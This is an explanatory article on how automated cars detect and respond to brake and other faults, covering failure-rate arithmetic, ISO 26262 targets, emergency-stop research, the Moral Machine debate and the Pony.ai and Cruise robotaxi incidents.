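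A driver-assistance feature can often turn itself off and leave the driving to the driver. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) explains that a system has to keep operating when turning it off would not immediately bring the car to a safe state. In such a system, the logic that chooses between the main and fallback channels must choose correctly and complete the switch within the fault-tolerant time interval.

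The end of the interval is partly a matter of opinion. In the example, the 0.9 seconds end at the last moment when the car can still stop in time. An engineer who counted to the collision would get 2.9 seconds at a steady 50 km/h, but braking that began in the last 2 seconds would be too late to prevent it. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that engineers can record the time of a fault definitively, but use subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. An interval in a design document therefore depends on the traffic situation and the chosen endpoint.

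*Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports response times measured on an automated vehicle. Researchers injected anomalies and counted any detection that took longer than 0.5 seconds as a miss. In two of the tests, the vehicle had stopped 1.07 and 1.25 seconds after detection. Even with excellent brakes, a car can't stop that quickly from much more than 40 km/h, so we can learn little from these tests about motorway speeds. The researchers also found that detection can take longer when an anomaly grows gradually into a hazard.

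According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, a function spread over many electronic units accumulates delays, and moving it onto one central computer reduces them. But the central computer is then a single point of failure unless designers duplicate it.

Faster electronics help less with a fault that appears only under hard braking. A brake booster that can no longer build more than 40 bar may have been that way for months, but the first evidence comes when the car needs more pressure in an emergency. By then the planner has already chosen a speed and a gap that assume healthy brakes. Detecting the fault within a tenth of a second would still let the car try a backup, but it would be too late to approach at a lower speed.

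### A backup that has already failed

In the queue example, the backup brakes worked. If they have already failed without anyone noticing, the car has no brakes when the main unit fails.

Suppose, as before, that each of the two units fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the other, and that each test of the backup finds every fault. A failed backup goes unnoticed for half the test interval on average, so the rate at which the car loses both is

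main failure rate × backup failure rate × half the test interval

With a test every hour, the rate of double failures is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.5, or 5 in 100 billion per hour. With a test every 10,000 hours, the same hardware has a rate of 5 in 10 million per hour, which is 10,000 times higher. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 4,000 hours a year, would have about six double failures a year with the less frequent tests and one in roughly 1,700 years with hourly tests.

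Engineers outside the car industry use the same arithmetic. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025), which covers equipment that limits the harm from events such as fires, converts between a part's failure rate and the chance that it has already failed when it is needed. A chance of 2.1 in 1,000 corresponds to a rate of 4.8 in 10 million per hour, which matches the formula for a part tested once a year.

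Real tests miss some faults. The start-up test described earlier that missed a tenth of them left about a 1 in 500 chance that the backup had already failed. Multiplying that by the main unit's failure rate gives a 2 in 100 million chance per hour of losing both, about 400 times the chance with a perfect hourly test.

Monitoring can also fail unnoticed. In Compliance's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016) gives an example from power steering, where a check on the motor current opens a relay if the current is implausibly high. If the relay fails first, the car steers as before. If the chip that drives the motor then fails, the relay can't cut the power and the motor may turn the wheels by itself. The relay is tested at every start-up, about once an hour, but it can still be broken during a drive because the test could not detect that kind of fault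 or because the relay failed after passing.

Adding more sensors doesn't always help. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) models a steering controller with three redundant sensors that vote. The controller always detects a sensor that shuts down, but a sensor that drifts appears to work. If two drift, they outvote the good one. The same could happen with three brake pressure sensors, and the controller would then reject the only correct reading.

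### The targets in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 sorts safety requirements into four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. According to the chipmaker Infineon, hardware is assessed under the standard by two percentages and, separately, by the remaining risk that random failures will violate a safety goal such as "the car must not lose its braking".

- **Single-point fault metric:** at least 99 per cent at ASIL D. This is the share of the hardware's total failure rate that remains after subtracting faults that violate the safety goal directly, either because nothing monitors them or because the monitoring misses them. *SG- Safety Goal*, a blog post on the standard, gives this target.
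- **Latent fault metric:** at least 90 per cent at ASIL D, according to *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*, a set of online notes. This is the share of the remaining failure rate that isn't latent.
- **Probabilistic metric for hardware failures:** below 10 failures in a billion hours at ASIL D, as In Compliance's article reports. Engineers write this as 10 FIT, for "failures in time".

Suppose a brake unit's parts fail at a combined rate of 1,000 FIT, or once in a million hours. At ASIL D, at most 10 FIT may come from faults that violate the safety goal directly. Of the other 990, up to 99 FIT may be latent. At that limit, about one car in 1,000 would have a latent fault in this unit after 10,000 hours without an inspection. The standard allows this because a latent fault does no harm until something else fails, and the overall limit of 10 FIT still applies.

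*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the standard counts a fault under the latent metric if a redundant mechanism exists and under the single-point metric if not. A stuck valve in a car's only brake unit therefore counts against the single-point target of 99 per cent. If the car has a second unit, the same fault counts against the latent target of 90 per cent, which is easier to meet.

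A backup unit helps only if the car detects that the main one has failed. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) studies a guidance system that must keep working for some time after a fault, such as 10 seconds. The system violates its ASIL D safety goal if both the main and safety paths fail, or if the main path fails undetected.

With a perfect hourly test, the pair of brake units from the earlier example has a failure rate of 0.05 FIT, far below the limit of 10 FIT. If the test misses a tenth of the faults, the rate is about 20 FIT, which exceeds the limit. The shared battery in the earlier calculation of common-cause failure would add 100 FIT by itself, however often the car tested its backup.

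### What the targets leave out

The targets cover random hardware failures, not programming mistakes. ISO 26262 classes programming mistakes as systematic faults and sets rules for the development process intended to prevent them. If a programming mistake causes the planner to wrongly process a correct warning from the brake controller, that fault isn't counted in the FIT total.

The percentages also leave out much of the brake system. The guidelines to the standard (ISO, 2018) limit it to electrical and electronic systems and offer only a framework for considering mechanical and hydraulic parts. The standard also excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken. The percentages therefore don't cover a hardened seal or pads that fade on a long descent, though either can lengthen a stop as much as a dead circuit board.

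ISO 26262 normally treats combinations of three or more independent faults as safe unless the safety concept shows otherwise. That is reasonable when each fault is rare and someone soon finds it, but less so for a robotaxi that might have a leaking seal and a stuck fluid-level switch for weeks before its backup pump fails.

The failure rates are also uncertain. In Compliance warns that data on electronic parts vary widely, and that analysts tend to treat events as independent when observation would show they are connected. It describes the resulting calculation as a record of the analyst's best understanding, not as proof of safety.

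The ISO standard has a class for faults that the driver perceives, separate from detected and latent faults, but these can become latent in a driverless car. The ASIL also depends on whether the people involved could control the outcome of a hazard. A rating that assumed a driver would press the pedal may therefore be too low for the same booster in a driverless car.

The figure of 10 FIT is an average over time and over every car of that design, so it can't replace a measurement of the car now approaching a junction. For a car whose backup failed yesterday, the chance of losing all its brakes in the next hour is 1 in 100,000, which is 200,000 times the rate calculated for the design with hourly tests. The planner can slow the car to allow for that risk only if something in the car has detected the failed backup and reported it.

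## What the car can do once it knows its brakes are failing

Suppose the driving software detects, at 100 km/h on a dry motorway, that one of the car's two diagonal brake circuits has failed. It now needs to re-estimate how hard the car can brake, adjust its speed and following distance to match, and choose where to end the trip.

### Slowing down and choosing where to stop

The remaining circuit can slow the car at up to 4.4 metres per second squared, so the planner might assume 4 to leave a margin. If the brake controller reports a fault but not how much braking remains, the planner can start by assuming a low limit, such as 2.3, and raise it after the car has braked harder than that without trouble.

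The new braking figure immediately increases the following distance the car needs. In the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula, with the same response time and accelerations as before, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs a gap of 35 metres if it can brake at 6 m/s², and 69 metres if it can brake at only 4 m/s². If the car eases off at 1 m/s² to 90 km/h, the required gap falls to 49 metres while the car ahead pulls away, so the gap is safe again after about six seconds. Until then, an emergency stop by the car ahead could cause a collision. Braking harder would shorten this period, but it would also surprise whoever is behind.

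The software then has to decide how much further to drive. If the remaining circuit fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that it fails is 1 in 600,000 during a ten-minute drive to a depot and 1 in 12 million during a 30-second manoeuvre to the hard shoulder. Those odds hold only if the two circuits fail independently. If a failing battery caused the first fault and also powers the remaining brakes, those brakes may fail within minutes. If the software can't identify the fault, the car should therefore stop sooner than it would with a confirmed burst hose.

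A reasonable policy would be:

1. Continue at reduced speed if the cause is known, the remaining braking is enough for the roads ahead, and another way of stopping is still in reserve.
2. Pull over if the car can still steer and see its way to the roadside, but has no reserve or an unexplained fault.
3. Stop in lane if the car can't reach the roadside, or if its braking is fading so fast that it may not be able to stop later.

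### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers use the terms for these outcomes inconsistently. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that ISO 26262 and SAE J3016 don't define the terms and that research papers give several conflicting definitions. Some authors call a system fail-operational only if it keeps its full function after a fault, while others require only enough function to reach a safe stop.

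The taxonomy classifies a system's response to a fault by whether the system stays in a safe state (one that poses no unreasonable risk), whether it still does its job, and whether it does that job at nominal performance (the level expected of a fault-free system).

- **Fail-safe:** the system stops doing its job and moves to a defined condition that keeps it in a safe state.
- **Fail-degraded:** it continues, below nominal performance, in a safe state.
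- **Fail-operational:** it continues with at least nominal performance, in a safe state.
- **Fail-unsafe:** it can't maintain a safe state.

If the motor of one front brake short-circuits in a car with a separate electric brake at each wheel, the controller cuts that motor's power and the pads release. That brake is fail-safe because, although it no longer slows the wheel, it doesn't lock it. On a dry road, the tyres have enough grip for the other three brakes to slow this illustrative car at about 6 metres per second squared. The brake system as a whole is fail-operational for this fault if the specification requires 5 metres per second squared, but fail-degraded if it requires 8. The car is fail-safe if it then pulls over, ends its trip and holds itself with the parking brake.

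A claim that a car has "fail-operational brakes" means little unless it states the required performance and the faults it covers. Stolte and colleagues point out that a single uncovered combination of faults invalidates the label for the whole system. Carmakers commonly assume only one fault at a time.

Detection also affects how a failure is classified. A car that has lost half its braking can be fail-degraded if the planner slows down to match, but the same loss makes it fail-unsafe if the planner has no information about it.

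### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016 requires a minimal risk condition to reduce the risk of a crash, but doesn't specify how low the risk has to be. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an interim industry paper, notes that the definition has no acceptance criteria for any particular situation.

International documents differ on whether such a stop is safe. According to Stolte and colleagues, a draft of ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without a fault, equated the minimal risk condition with a safe state. The ISO technical report TR 4804 distinguishes the two, so a car can reach its minimal risk condition and still pose an unreasonable risk, for example by stopping just over the crest of a hill on an unlit motorway.

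Some looseness in the definition is reasonable, because a car whose driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic may be physically unable to reach the shoulder. But a definition that accepts whatever the car manages to do is circular. According to the essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, any system that reliably comes to some kind of stop would then qualify as Level 4, and the difference from Level 3 would disappear.

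The essay proposes splitting the term in two. The "attainable" condition is the best the car can do with its current faults. The "expected" condition is the best the rest of the vehicle and the road would allow if the ADS were working properly, which normally means stopping outside a travel lane. If a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors and the car stops in its lane because it can't detect the shoulder, it has reached the attainable condition but not the expected one. That counts as a failure of the ADS, even if stopping there was the right decision.

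The split would help in judging how a car responds to brake failure. Suppose a car could have reached the shoulder with its backup brake, but the software misread the fault report and stopped the car in the fast lane. The developer could call that a minimal risk condition under the SAE definition, but it would count as a failure under the essay's definition.

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium prefers that a car park outside the traffic lanes, but accepts a controlled stop in the lane for some faults, such as an actuator that still doesn't carry out its command after the car has tried its countermeasures. The consortium asked standards bodies to work out when a car should stop trying to reach the roadside. It also wanted every automated car to be able to make a controlled stop at all times, and to stay stationary afterwards without electrical power. Electric parking brakes usually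 stay clamped without power because the screw that presses the pads doesn't turn back by itself.

### Slowing down without the normal brakes

A car with no brakes at all slows very little. At 100 km/h on a level road, air and rolling resistance slow it by about 0.25 metres per second squared, or a little under 1 km/h every second. A 5 per cent uphill slope adds another 0.5 metres per second squared.

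Drive motors slow the car much better. If the two-tonne car can regenerate 100 kilowatts through its rear wheels, whose grip limits deceleration to 3.7 metres per second squared, it would slow from 100 km/h to walking pace in about 150 metres. The parking brake could then finish the stop. This distance is three and a half times as long as with working brakes, but within the 168 metres that US rules allow after a partial brake failure.

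The planner can't always add together the deceleration from each backup. At 50 km/h the motor could supply 3.6 metres per second squared and the parking brake 1.9, for a total of 5.5. If both act on the rear wheels, the rear tyres allow only 3.7, and braking harder would lock the wheels. If the motor drives the front wheels, most of the 5.5 is available.

If the brakes fail unevenly, the car can still brake hard on the working wheels, provided that it can steer. In the example with one failed front brake, hard braking on the other three wheels produces a turning moment of about 4,400 newton-metres towards the working front brake. With axles 2.8 metres apart, side forces of about 1,600 newtons at the front and rear tyres cancel it. The rear tyres lose only about 3 per cent of their braking grip in supplying their share, so the stopping distance increases only slightly. Delay is the bigger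 danger, because the steering has to react before the car has turned far out of its lane.

Tyres can also slow a car by sliding slightly sideways. In an ordinary car, even a violent swerve at 0.8 g with the front wheels turned by 10 degrees produces only about 0.7 metres per second squared of braking this way. A car that can steer each wheel separately could point the left and right wheels towards each other, so that the sideways forces cancel and the drag remains. With the wheels at 8 degrees and all four tyres at their limit of grip, that would give about 1.2 metres per second squared. This braking is weak, but it needs no pads, fluid or motor torque at the wheels.

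### What researchers have tried

Much research addresses how to keep a damaged car under control. Stolte (2021), in *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control*, surveyed 172 publications in which the healthy actuators compensate for a failed motor, brake or steering unit, or for a burst tyre. Many of them describe a faulty actuator with the same short formula:

u_f = ε × u + u₊

Here u is the command, u_f is what the actuator delivers, ε is its effectiveness between 0 and 1, and u₊ is an unwanted addition. Pads that have lost 20 per cent of their friction have an ε of 0.8. A caliper stuck half on has an ε of 0 and a constant u₊. A booster that works normally but can't exceed 40 bar doesn't fit the formula well, so other researchers describe such faults as a reduced range of possible outputs.

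Among publications on drive and brake faults, 66 studied a wheel with no torque and 54 studied a wheel with a reduced torque range. Only 15 studied a constant unwanted torque, and only six studied a wheel that locks or spins.

The most common design, which Stolte found in 73 publications, has two layers. The upper layer works out the total force and turning moment that the car needs to stay on course. The lower layer, which engineers call control allocation, divides this force and moment among the actuators that still work. If the left front brake fails, the lower layer might brake harder at the other wheels and add steering to hold the car straight. In 44 publications, a computer works out the division by solving an optimisation problem while the car is driving. The upper layers range from simple feedback controllers to model predictive control, which repeatedly simulates the next few seconds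 and picks the best commands.

Some designs use the brakes as a backup for steering. If the steering motor fails, braking one front wheel harder than the other can turn both wheels, provided the suspension geometry is suitable. In these designs, a brake fault also removes the steering backup.

These studies have encouraging results on staying in a lane but contain little about stopping distance. Only six of the publications on failed actuators aim purely at controlling the car's speed. In addition, 107 publications study cars with a separate motor driving each wheel, a design Stolte associates with future cars rather than those in production.

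Most of the evidence comes from simulation. Each team also chose its own car, speed and manoeuvre, so nobody can say which method is best. Stolte asked for more tests on real roads, a common set of test conditions and, above all, for researchers to report where their methods stop working. A developer needs to know that limit to choose a safe speed after a fault, and a demonstration in which the simulated car stays on course does not show it.

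### An emergency stop set in advance

All of these methods need a working computer. A lightning strike or a deliberate electromagnetic pulse could disable a car's electronics and every electronic backup. *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, describes a system for that case, with a prototype in a Volkswagen Golf. The electronics select an emergency stop while they still work, and hydraulic and mechanical parts carry it out if the electronics fail.

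1. A small tank, called a piston accumulator, stores brake fluid under pressure.
2. Several times a second, a planning computer works out how hard the car should brake if everything failed right now, and sets a regulating valve to match.
3. A watchdog signal keeps a second valve closed. If the electronics die, the signal stops and that valve opens.
4. The stored fluid flows through the regulating valve to the brakes. The regulating valve stays where it was, so the car brakes at a constant pressure until it stops.

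The design also includes a light lock that holds the steering wheel at its last angle, so the car follows a predictable arc.

Braking as hard as possible would be simpler than adjusting the stop to the conditions, and the researchers agree that it's usually safest at low speed on dry city streets. On a motorway with a car close behind, a gentler stop gives the other driver time to react. On a wet road, hard braking without anti-lock control may cause a skid. The car should also avoid stopping on railway tracks or in a junction.

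Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues (2020), in *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver*, explain how the computer chooses the braking level. It starts with a map of predicted risk, which assigns a penalty to each point along the road at each moment in the next 10 seconds. The car already has most of this information from its normal planning. The computer then tries decelerations between 1 and 9 metres per second squared and picks the one with the lowest expected penalty.

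The electronics could fail at any moment in the next quarter of a second, and each moment gives a slightly different stopping point. The valve also takes up to 0.08 seconds to move, so in the worst case there is a 32 per cent chance that a failure within the interval happens while the valve is between two settings. Duerr and colleagues add up the penalties along the road once, in advance, and find the total for any stretch by subtracting one running total from another. This gives the same answer as checking every braking level against every failure time, with about an eighth of the computation. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, one round of planning takes about 30 milliseconds.

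Changing brake settings near a railway crossing can be a problem because the regulating valve passes through the settings in between. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h might be 12 metres from a crossing that is 8 metres wide. Braking at 9 m/s² would stop it after 11 metres, just short of the rails, and braking at 3.5 m/s² would stop it after 28 metres, clear of the far side. As the valve moves between these settings, it passes through 6 m/s², which would stop the car after 16 metres, on the rails. Beyerer and colleagues add another valve that switches the car to a fixed setting, such as full braking, while the regulating valve moves. The planner has to look further ahead to use it, which raises the planning time to about 120 milliseconds.

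The team made 70 test stops with the prototype from about 30, 50 and 70 km/h, with anti-lock braking and stability control switched off. For each combination of speed and valve setting, the stopping paths agreed to within 6 metres. In separate tests in another car, with the driver holding the wheel straight, the sideways spread was less than a metre (one standard deviation) over a 90-metre stop. The tests took place on closed sites in good conditions, before the steering lock had been built.

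The system also depends on the brakes being in good mechanical condition. Beyerer and colleagues exclude mechanical failures such as damaged brakes, and the planner assumes that each valve setting gives a known deceleration. If the pads in the railway example have lost a quarter of their friction, the setting for 9 metres per second squared gives only 6.75. The car then needs 14 metres instead of 11 and stops on the crossing. Nothing can correct the error after the electronics fail, so the planner needs an accurate estimate of pad friction beforehand.

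### Stopping in traffic

A car stopped in a live lane is itself a hazard. A driver who approaches at 100 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 97 metres to stop. The driver can easily see that far on a straight road in daylight, but may not be able to around a bend or in fog. The failing car can't always reach the roadside. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium describes a car in stop-and-go traffic that loses its main power supply and uses up its reserve before it can get to the shoulder.

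In large robotaxi fleets, many cars can stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo robotaxis stopped in the streets. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that a surge of these requests caused delays. The company suspended its service during the outage.

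On 31 March 2026, around a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, some with passengers inside. The city's police said the preliminary cause was a system failure.

Neither company reported a brake fault, and stopping may well have been the right choice for each individual car. But while a burst hose stops one car, an error that makes the software misread the brake status could stop every car running the same version, and the stranded cars could block the ambulances and recovery trucks trying to reach them. Fleet operators therefore need a way to move stopped cars quickly, and they have a reason to prefer stopping at the roadside even when stopping in lane would be simpler.

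### The Moral Machine

The best-known discussion of brake failure in driverless cars is a psychology study, *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018), which used an online game about a driverless car whose brakes suddenly fail. In each scenario, the player chooses whether the car stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. Sometimes one of the groups is the car's passengers.

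Each session had 13 scenarios. The game varied nine features, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Because it mixed these at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the players' choices. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than elderly ones, though this preference was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The players were volunteers and tended to be young, male and well educated, so the results don't represent the world's population.

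The scenario assumes that the car has detected the total loss of its brakes, can still steer accurately, and has no other way to slow down. All three assumptions are doubtful. A fault that appears only under hard braking gives no warning until the car is already trying to stop. A car that can steer usually has electrical power, so it can probably also use its motors or parking brake. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h with people 30 metres ahead. A parking brake that slows it at 1.9 metres per second squared would cut the impact speed to about 32 km/h. With regenerative braking on the front wheels as well, the car could stop in under 20 metres.

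Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, makes a similar objection to such dilemmas in general. He argues that their assumptions are in tension, because the car must have enough control to choose a victim but not enough to avoid the crash. De Freitas, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, add that these situations would be extremely rare and that a car would be unlikely to recognise one or act on it in time.

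Others object that the Moral Machine game left out an option. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) also let people choose to treat everyone equally, and most preferred this for features such as sex and social status. This suggests that the game partly created the preferences it measured, since players could not choose to ignore a person's status.

Defenders reply that unlikely thought experiments can still be useful. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2020) argues that unrealistic cases can help identify which moral principles should guide a car's design. Awad and colleagues argued that policymakers should know where public opinion differs from expert advice, because people may refuse to accept cars whose rules they find wrong, but they didn't propose letting the public vote on who should die.

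Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), who had all worked on the Moral Machine, offered a more practical reply in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care About the Ethics of Autonomous Cars*. They argue that a car's small decisions, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, shift risk from one group to another and, over millions of journeys, determine who gets hurt, even though the car never has to pick a victim.

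The game's scenario is a poor guide to designing brakes, as its critics say, but the argument about shifting risk does apply to brake design. A robotaxi with one working brake circuit can stop at once in its lane, which puts its passengers and the drivers behind at risk, or drive slowly to a lay-by, which puts pedestrians at risk if the remaining circuit fails on the way. Developers make this trade-off when they write the rules for pulling over, whether or not they think of it as an ethical choice.

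## When the fault detector is wrong

Any check in a car can report a fault that does not exist, and the car may pull over because of this false alarm. Two well-documented cases come from California, and neither involved a brake failure. In Fremont in 2021, a false alarm switched off a Pony.ai test car's driving system, and the car crashed. In San Francisco in 2023, a false alarm stopped a Cruise robotaxi that was dragging a pedestrian.

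### Pony.ai: a rounding error shuts down the driving system

Pony.ai develops automated driving systems. On 28 October 2021 it was testing a car in Fremont when one of the planning software's self-checks went wrong. Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), the defect report that the company filed with NHTSA, gives the sequence:

1. The software ran a diagnostic check for mismatches in its location data.
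2. The check misinterpreted tiny rounding errors as a mismatch, although the location was correct.
3. The check shut down the automated driving system while the car was moving.
4. Less than 2.5 seconds later, the car's momentum carried it into a small street sign on the median. Nobody was hurt.

Rounding errors are normal in computer arithmetic because computers store most fractions approximately. In the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 plus 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004, so a test of whether the sum equals 0.3 fails. The errors grow when a program stores a large number in a small format. Fremont lies about 4,150,000 metres north of the equator, and a 32-bit number of that size can change only in steps of 25 centimetres. Two programs that store the same position in different formats can therefore disagree by up to 12.5 centimetres. Pony.ai didn't publish its code, so the exact error is unknown.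 The usual remedy is to accept small differences, such as those up to half a metre. As with the threshold for a braking residual, too wide a tolerance would let real mismatches through.

The rounding error explains the shutdown, but a shutdown shouldn't cause a crash. Pony.ai attributes the car's last 2.5 seconds of motion to momentum and doesn't identify anything that was steering or braking it. At 40 km/h, for example, a car travels 28 metres in that time. If its brake controller braked at 5 metres per second squared as soon as commands stopped arriving, it would stop in about 12 metres.

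Braking alone may not be enough on a bend, where the car also has to steer. A second computer could do both, as in Waymo's published design. More simply, the main computer could keep sending the steering and brake controllers a short path that ends in a stop, which they would follow if the updates ceased. A safety driver could also take over, but would have only about a second to notice and react.

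Shutting down was also out of proportion to the suspected fault. A wrong location doesn't disable the brakes, steering or cameras, so a car with a real mismatch could still follow the lane markings and slow down.

Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated all its affected cars the next day. The fix it reported changes only how the check handles rounding errors. Unless Pony.ai also changed how the system responds when the check finds a mismatch, a real mismatch could still have shut down the system at speed.

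In February 2022, NHTSA told Pony.ai that it considered the error a safety defect and asked for a formal report. The recall covered three units. Pony.ai argued that it had not put its system into interstate commerce because it had never sold the system or taken it out of California. NHTSA rejected that argument in *Software Error May Cause ADS Shutdown* (2022), a letter acknowledging the recall, partly because the company operated the cars on public roads.

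### Cruise: a working sensor that looked broken

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, published two investigations of its crash in a single filing (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the technical causes. Cruise commissioned both and removed confidential passages from Exponent's analysis. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combines their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

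On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody on board. Times in the table are measured from when the Cruise car hit her.

| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
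| −0.25 | The driving software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at about 30 km/h, and the software classes the impact as a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control responds as her body resists the car's motion |
| 5.8 | The left rear wheel's rotation has drifted too far from that of the others, and the car enters a degraded state |
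| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres |

The collision software used the most recent object tracking to work out where the impact had occurred. Just before the impact, the laser sensors could see only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The tracking therefore placed her beside the car, although she was in front of it. The software also did not keep classifying her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this made no difference to what happened next, because the software treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person.

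The software was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision and to pull over out of traffic after a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't treat the position as a stopping place. The car reached about 12 km/h with the woman underneath.

A diagnostic then reported a "failed wheel speed sensor", according to Quinn Emanuel's report, as quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was...* (2024). The law firm wrote that the left rear wheel was spinning on top of the woman's leg, at a different speed from the other wheels. Exponent mentions only an accumulated difference in rotation. The car was based on the Chevrolet Bolt, whose motor drives the front wheels, so the rear wheel may have been turning more slowly than the others.

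Either way, the sensor was probably reporting the wheel's movement correctly, and the fault detector misinterpreted it. Exponent found no evidence that a sensor or other hardware failure contributed to the crash. On an ordinary road, all four wheels cover nearly the same distance, so if one wheel's count drifts away from the rest, either its sensor is faulty or the wheel really is turning differently. Wheelspin usually ends within a second or two, so a lasting difference normally points to the sensor, but a wheel resting on a person can also turn differently for longer than that.

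The car had other evidence that could have corrected the explanation. It had recorded a collision less than six seconds earlier, and both anti-lock braking and traction control had since been active. Throughout, a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs, which the software briefly detected but did not classify or track. If the software had treated any unexplained resistance after a collision as a possible trapped person, it could have stopped the car when traction control responded, two seconds before the wheel-speed diagnosis.

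Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that after a crash with a pedestrian, a driverless car should wait for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to move. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, but the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second before moving off.

The wrong diagnosis made the car stop. Otherwise it could have continued for up to 30 metres in search of a place to stop. Koopman counts the degraded state among the things that went right, although the software never recognised that somebody was trapped.

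That outcome depended on how Cruise had ranked the supposed fault. Its cars had five degraded states. In states 1 and 2, a car could finish its shift or its current trip. In state 3, it pulled over and parked. In state 4, it slowed gradually to a stop while steering away from places such as junctions, and in state 5 it stopped quickly in its lane. Exponent describes the response as an immediate stop, while Koopman identifies it as the gradual stop of state 4. The timing supports Koopman, since the car took three seconds to stop from no more than 12 km/h, an average deceleration of at most 1.2 metres per second squared. If Cruise had ranked a failed wheel-speed sensor as state 3, the car would have pulled over, which it was already doing.

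### What Cruise changed and what regulators did

The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided the data didn't justify it. According to Quinn Emanuel, Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without human drivers. It said that the car's behaviour after hitting the pedestrian was a risk to the public and that Cruise had failed to disclose the pull-over at a meeting the day after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably tried to show the department the full video over a poor internet connection, but that its staff should have described the dragging themselves. The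 firm did not find that they had intended to mislead regulators.

Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It said the updated software would have kept the car where it was after the first stop. Cruise also created the post of chief safety officer, and its chief executive left. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation in January 2025, notes that Cruise had ceased business operations by then and that none of its driving systems remained on public roads.

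In the recall, Cruise described the defect as the decision to pull over, not the wheel-speed diagnosis. If wheels spinning on gravel had sometimes triggered the same diagnosis, and an engineer had therefore made the check more tolerant before the crash, the fleet would have made fewer needless stops. But on 2 October the car might have dragged the woman much further.

### How small error rates add up across a fleet

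A check that is almost always right can still raise many false alarms if it runs often enough. Take a fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, with a brake check that runs ten times a second. That makes

3,000 × 10 × 3,600 × 10 = 1.08 billion checks a day

If one check in a million gives a false reading and each false reading raises an alarm, the fleet has about 1,080 false alarms a day. If each one stops a car in its lane for ten minutes, the fleet blocks lanes for a total of 180 hours a day.

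The usual remedy is to require several agreeing readings in a row, which is the persistence time described earlier. How much this helps depends on whether the errors are independent. Random electrical noise may affect one reading but not the next, while a persistent cause, such as a wheel resting on an obstacle, produces the same wrong reading repeatedly. The table shows the false alarms in the fleet for three probabilities that a false reading is followed by another.

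| Readings needed in a row | Independent errors (one in a million) | 10% chance of repeating | 90% chance of repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,080 a day | 1,080 a day | 1,080 a day |
| 2 | 1 in 2.5 years | 108 a day | 972 a day |
| 3 | 1 in 2.5 million years | 11 a day | 875 a day |

Manufacturers should be cautious about claiming tiny false-alarm rates calculated by multiplying probabilities. Multiplying is valid only if the errors are independent, and testing one car for a few weeks would not show whether they are.

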